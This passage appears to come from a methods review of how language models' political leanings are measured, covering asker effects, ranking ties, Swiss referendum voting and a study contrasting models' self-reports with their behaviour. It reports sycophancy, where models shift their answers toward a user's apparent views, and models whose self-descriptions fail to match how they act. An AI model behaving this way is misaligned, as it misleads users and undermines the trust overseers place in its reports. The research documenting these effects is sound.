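This result is suggestive, but a model that considers the Democratic answer correct may assume that a researcher wants the correct answer. In that case, its reply would reflect its own lean, not a guess about the researcher's politics. The models also rated the default asker's ideology at 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The researchers call that slightly left of centre, but it is only 0.1 below the midpoint of 4.

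Other neutral askers had little effect. On the same 30 items, the researchers measured the distance between the models' answers and those of Democrats, on a scale from 0 to 1. Introducing the asker as an ordinary American or a retiree increased the distance by about 0.03, and introducing them as a student doing homework left it almost unchanged. Introducing them as a conservative Republican increased it by 0.47. If an imagined left-wing academic asker caused most of the default lean, we would expect introducing a retiree to have reduced that lean more.

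The models may also have taken "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. The think-tank introduction, "I'm a researcher at the Heritage Foundation", is hard to read that way, and it also moved the models to the right, but by less. So the models probably do adapt to the asker, though part of the larger effect may come from following what looks like an instruction.

### Do models further to the left move more?

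Törnberg and Schimmel report that models that started further left tended to move further right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They treat this as a sign of accommodation, arguing that a model with firm left-wing views should resist the conservative introduction.

The correlation comes from six models, which gives a p-value of about 0.06 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.98. It also uses the starting score twice. Let $x$ be a model's score at the start, negative for left, and $y$ its score with the conservative asker. The starting lean is $-x$ and the movement is $y - x$. Even if $x$ and $y$ are unrelated, the two quantities have a correlation of

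$$\frac{\sigma_x}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

where $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations of the two scores. If the scores are equally spread out, this is 0.71. A correlation of 0.80 is therefore close to what we would get if a model's starting position told us nothing about where it ended up.

The paper's appendix allows a better check because it gives each model's scores on the 30 items. The starting lean correlates with the movement at about 0.83 in these scores, while the formula gives 0.57 for unrelated starting and final scores with the same spreads. Correlating the starting lean with the final position avoids using the same number twice, and gives only about 0.55, with a p-value near 0.26. Models that start further left may well end further right, but six models are too few to establish this. The evidence that models react by different amounts is much better,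 because it comes from the movements themselves.

A larger study of sycophancy, *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026), supports that conclusion with newer models. It measured how far 18 models' support for factual claims follows the user's apparent belief. A score of 20 means the model's support moves about a fifth as far as the user's apparent belief does. In conversations about politically polarising claims, scores ranged from −5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to +37 for Grok 4.1 Fast. A user's apparent views clearly don't affect all models equally, although the study tested factual claims rather than political values.

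### Reporting a ranking with its ties

Botas and colleagues also show a better way to publish a ranking. Their 18 models make 153 pairs, and they count two models as separated only if the data support the order:

1. They draw propositions at random from their set of 349, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size. All the models get the same draw, so a set that happens to raise every score doesn't affect the comparison.
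2. They recalculate the models' scores on the new set and take the difference for each pair.
3. They repeat this 10,000 times. A pair is separated if the middle 95% of its differences exclude zero, and otherwise it is a tie.

On conversational prompts, 138 of the 153 pairs were separated. The exact order of all 18 models came up in only 6% of the resampled sets of propositions, so the numbered list alone would overstate the precision. On average, 137.9 of the 138 separated pairs kept their direction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers picked those pairs using the propositions they then resampled. Leaving out any one of the seven topics is a harder test, and it reversed none of the separated pairs. When the researchers used a third judge model to re-score a sample from eight models, some pairs became ties, but no separated pair reversed.

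Ties don't always sort models into separate groups. Eight models, from Gemini 3.5 Flash (+23) to Grok 4.6 (+14), form a chain in which neighbours are tied, but models further apart may differ clearly. It is therefore better to list the pairs that differ clearly than to assign shared ranks. With 153 comparisons at the 95% level, about eight pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all the models were equal.

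Resampling propositions covers only the error from the choice of propositions. A political ranking meant for users in several languages should also place one model above another only if that order holds in each language. We can apply a simple version of this rule to Levy Yeyati and colleagues' results, again using two standard errors of run-to-run noise as the threshold for a clear gap. On the economic axis, the only clear gaps in English are between Mistral Large and the other four models, and all four reverse in Spanish. So none of the ten pairs passes, even though every score is left of zero. On the social axis, four pairs pass, because GPT-3.5 is clearly less libertarian than each of the other models in all three languages.

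## Whether placements and rankings carry over to other tests and to concrete decisions

Varying a questionnaire's language or the asker's politics still tests only how a model answers questionnaires, while most people who ask about a chatbot's politics care about other tasks, such as explaining a bill or advising someone how to vote. Röttger and colleagues found that two models often opposed in free text what they had accepted in multiple choice, and Sakhawat and colleagues found that questionnaire scores did not significantly predict errors in rating news articles. Two studies from 2026 extend this work, one to political votes and the other to ordinary conversation.

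### A Swiss questionnaire and 48 referenda

Barmettler (2026), in *The Invisible Coalition Partner* (also circulated as *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*), tested the same models on a questionnaire and on real referenda. The questionnaire was the 2023 parliamentary election version of Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application. Barmettler used 67 of its 75 questions, leaving out eight budget questions that have a different format. Each of the 67 has four possible answers, scored 100 (yes), 75 (rather yes), 25 (rather no) and 0 (no).

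Barmettler compared 66 models with 184 of the 200 members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. A principal component analysis of the politicians' answers gave a left–right axis, and the models clustered in a narrow band to the left of the parliament's average. The nearest party was the Social Democrats for 25 models, the Green Liberals for 21 and the Centre for 20.

Nine leading models, each from a different developer, then voted on 48 federal referenda held between March 2021 and February 2025. The prompt contained text from the booklet that the government sends to voters, and the model had to reply yes or no. Each model voted in German, French, Italian and Romansh, with three different amounts of booklet text, which makes 5,184 calls. The main results come from the German prompts with only the booklet's summary. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to vote on 47 of the 48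 referenda in that condition, so these results cover eight models.

Barmettler compared these votes with the official recommendations of six parties. From left to right, the parties are the Social Democrats, the Greens, the Green Liberals, the Centre, the Liberals and the Swiss People's Party.

### From the left to the centre

For each model, Barmettler calculated the rank correlation between a party's place in that order and the model's agreement with it. A value of −1 means agreement falls with every step to the right. The correlation averaged −0.77 on Smartvote and +0.34 on the referenda across the eight models. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4.1 percentage points more than with the Centre on Smartvote, but 21.6 points less on the referenda, where the Centre was the closest party for five of the eight.

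The positive correlation doesn't mean that the models became right-wing, because a rank correlation measures only whether agreement tends to rise or fall from left to right. It is a poor summary of agreement that peaks in the middle. Suppose a model agrees with the six parties, from left to right, on 40, 50, 60, 80, 70 and 45% of votes. It is closest to the Centre and about equally far from both ends, but its correlation is +0.37.

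All eight models moved in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible with eight models, so the change is unlikely to be due to just one or two of them. But they all voted on the same 48 proposals, so the p-value doesn't show whether a different set of referenda would give the same result.

The scoring also changed between the two tests. On Smartvote,

$$\text{agreement} = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{mean}\big((a_{\text{model}} - a_{\text{party}})^2\big)}{100^2}\right)$$

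If a model answers "rather yes" to every question and a party answers "rather no", they still score 75 despite taking opposite sides. The same disagreement on the referenda would score 0. Barmettler therefore warns against drawing strong conclusions from the size of the drops, but argues that a coarser scale would flatten the left-wing pattern without reversing it.

The order of two parties can change when answers are reduced to yes or no. Suppose a second party answers "rather yes" to half the questions and "no" to the other half. It scores about 72 with the same model, just below the first party's 75. If we count only which side each takes, the second party agrees with the model half the time and the first party never does, so their order reverses. This probably didn't happen on Smartvote, because the left-to-right pattern there also held for all 66 models when Barmettler used absolute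 differences, which penalize mild disagreement more. Reducing the Smartvote answers to yes or no would be a better check, and Barmettler has published the data needed for it.

Memory is a more serious problem, because the models' training data probably included news coverage of the results.

| Model | Voted Yes (German) | Same vote in all four languages | Matched the referendum result (German) |
|---|---|---|---|
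| GPT-5.4 | 48% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 45% | 83% | 85% |
| Command A | 50% | 77% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65% | 58% | 73% |
| Mistral Large | 17% | 50% | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 54% | 81% | 70% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6% | 83% | 60% |

A model that always votes with the majority agrees with each party exactly as often as that party wins, so it will look closest to whichever parties win most. Remembering the results could therefore explain the move to the centre, though Barmettler argues that even perfect memory couldn't. GPT-5.4 and Claude matched the results best and were the most consistent across languages, as we would expect if they remembered them. Memory is a poorer explanation for DeepSeek, which matched only 70% of the results but followed the government's recommendation 89% of the time.

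Barmettler also reports no statistically significant drop in how often models matched the results of votes held after their release. Both example models did worse on those votes, with Command A falling from 80% to 75% and Llama 4 Maverick from 75% to 62.5%, but there were only eight such votes for each model. The two models came out in March and April 2025, after the last referendum in the stated period, so either the dates or the check must be wrong.

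Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when they face concrete trade-offs. But the two tests don't separate principles from trade-offs so clearly. One Smartvote question is about a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, and the Smartvote prompts included arguments for and against, while the main referendum prompts had only a summary. The parliamentary motions that Chen and colleagues used were also concrete, yet the models they tested still agreed most with left-wing parties. Those models were smaller and older. They also read only the clauses proposing an action, whereas the Swiss prompts gave the government's account of each proposal, so the source of the text may matter as much as how concrete it is.

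### Two models that almost always vote No

Grok voted No on 45 of the 48 referenda (94%) and Mistral on 40 (83%). Of the 48 proposals, 23 were progressive, meaning that left-wing parties recommended a Yes vote, and 17 were conservative. Grok rejected 21 of the progressive proposals and 16 of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 18 progressive and 15 conservative proposals. Neither model's rejection rate differed significantly between the two kinds. Barmettler calls this pattern change-aversion, since a No vote keeps things as they are.

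A party-agreement score can make this habit look like a political position. Suppose a left-wing party supports all 23 progressive proposals and opposes all 17 conservative ones, while a right-wing party does the reverse. A model that always votes No agrees with the left-wing party on 17 of the 40 votes (42.5%) and with the right-wing party on 23 (57.5%). It seems to lean right by 15 points only because the ballot contained more progressive proposals, and it would seem to lean left if the numbers were reversed.

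We can correct for a habit of voting No by averaging a model's share of left-wing votes on progressive proposals with its share on conservative ones, as Debevc and colleagues did for a habit of agreeing. A model that always votes No then gets 50%, because it takes the left-wing side on none of the progressive proposals and all of the conservative ones. The correction raises Grok's share from 45% to 51% and Mistral's from 50% to 55%, which leaves both close to an even split.

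Even "change-aversion" may overstate what the votes show about the models' attitudes. Mistral voted Yes on 17% of the referenda in German but on 82% of those it answered in Romansh. It refused to answer 20 of the 48 in Romansh, but even if we count every refusal as a No, it voted Yes on about 23. Because the pattern disappears in Romansh, it looks more like a habit of answering "Nein" than a dislike of change. A researcher could test this by asking whether voters should reject each proposal, since a model that dislikes change would then answer yes.

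The group's move to the centre doesn't depend on these two models, since the other six all move in that direction (p = 0.03).

### Why the null result on rankings is weak

Barmettler tested the ranking by comparing each model's position on the Smartvote axis with the direction of its referendum votes, measured as its agreement with the Social Democrats minus its agreement with the Swiss People's Party. The rank correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.55). Barmettler concludes that questionnaire positions and votes are "decoupled".

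Eight models are too few for that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.8 to +0.6. If the true correlation were 0.5, a study of this size would produce a significant result only about one time in five.

The models also had very similar questionnaire scores. On Smartvote, pairs of leading models agreed with each other 92.3% on average, compared with 88.6% for pairs of politicians from the same party. A narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even if the underlying relationship is strong. If two measures have a correlation of $r$ in a varied group, and a second group has only a fraction $u$ of its spread on the first measure, we would expect a correlation in the second group of

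$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

With $r = 0.7$ and $u = 0.25$, for example, the correlation falls to 0.24. For two of the eight models, Grok and Mistral, agreement with each party also depends largely on what was on the ballot. So the Swiss data are weak evidence against rankings, but they don't support them either. The test of the region claim was fairer because it didn't depend on differences between the models.

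Barmettler, an independent researcher, lists the study as a preprint. There appears to be no peer-reviewed version or replication by others.

### Self-description and behaviour in 25 models

The other study covers more models and measures behaviour directly, but it concerns conversational style instead of politics. Juan Manuel Contreras, also an independent researcher, asked in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* whether models' answers fail to predict their behaviour only because the questionnaires were designed for people. Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or declining ambiguous requests, and gave each item to each model 30 times.

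The answers to the agree–disagree items produced five traits: responsiveness (adapting to the user), deference, guardedness (caution and refusal), boldness (being original and opinionated) and verbosity. The models then responded to 20 everyday requests five times each, giving 2,500 responses. On the same five traits, 151 people rated 300 of the responses, and three language models each rated all 2,500 except those written by models from their own developer.

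Contreras correlated the models' descriptions of themselves with these ratings, so the results show directly whether the order of the models held:

| Trait | Self-report with human ratings | Corrected for unreliability | Human ratings with model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Deference | −0.10 | −0.18 | 0.25 |
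| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.18 | 0.63 |

The correction accounts for measurement noise. If the two measures have reliabilities $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$, a perfect relationship can produce a correlation of at most $\sqrt{r_{xx}r_{yy}}$. For verbosity this maximum is 0.56, so the observed correlation of 0.40 is corrected to 0.40/0.56 = 0.71.

Verbosity is the only trait for which the ranking of models carried over to a useful extent, and even there the models' self-reports barely predicted how many words they wrote (0.12). Guardedness is the clearest failure, because people and model judges largely agreed on which models were cautious, but the models' self-reports didn't match those judgments.

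We can translate these correlations into pairs of models. If both measures follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $r$, two randomly chosen models keep their order with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For the average correlation of 0.09, that is 53%, which is hardly better than tossing a coin. For verbosity it is 63%.

The ranking of two models can still be right by luck when both placements are wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick also described itself as less guarded than average, but people rated it 1.9 standard deviations more guarded than average. Llama was more guarded than Claude on both measures.

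The models' rankings differed even between two kinds of self-report. In sixty of the items, the model read a description of a situation and chose which of four responses it would give. The rankings from these items were unrelated to the rankings from direct statements about the same behaviours, with an average correlation of −0.07. Unstable scores can't explain this, because the models' trait scores from the direct statements correlated at 0.965 or higher between two halves of the runs.

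The study's confidence interval for the verbosity correlation runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The correlation for guardedness was +0.35 on the four requests meant to bring out caution, so part of the gap may come from requests that gave the models little reason to be cautious. An earlier version of the paper reported a positive correlation for guardedness, but it disappeared after Contreras corrected a scoring error.

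The result also depends on whether the judges are models or people. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.04, with no correction for testing several traits). With only model judges, a researcher might have concluded that the ranking carried over. Many political studies use a language model to label answers, so their conclusions could be wrong for the same reason.

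### What a result on one test supports

A placement applies only to the test that produced it. Average agreement between models and parties was 83.6% on Smartvote and 62.5% on the referenda, and the difference is partly due to how the two were scored. The Contreras study compares models with one another, so it doesn't show whether their average level of caution matched what they reported.

A region claim can cover similar tasks with the same reference group. The Smartvote results support "these models answer policy questions much as centre-left Swiss politicians do", but not "these models vote with the Swiss left". A researcher who wants to extend the claim to a different kind of task has to test models on that task. A handful of models may be enough if they all fall on the same side.

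A ranking of models on one test is only a hypothesis about their order on another. Testing that hypothesis requires many more models, with clearly different scores on the first test. Researchers also have to correct for habits such as always voting No before they compare the models' politics.

Neither study compared a model before and after a known round of training on both kinds of test. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models on Smartvote, and the newer model was further left in six pairs and further right in the other six. Weeber and colleagues provide the nearest evidence on whether shifts carry over. Their politically trained models also moved in the intended direction when they wrote short opinion pieces.

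A habit acquired in training could still look like a political shift. If a model that sided with the left on half of the 40 progressive and conservative Swiss proposals were trained into voting No every time, its share of left-wing votes would fall to 42.5%, and it would seem to have moved right. Calculating the left-wing share separately for progressive and conservative proposals and averaging the two would keep the result at 50%, provided the model had voted Yes at the same rate on both kinds before training.
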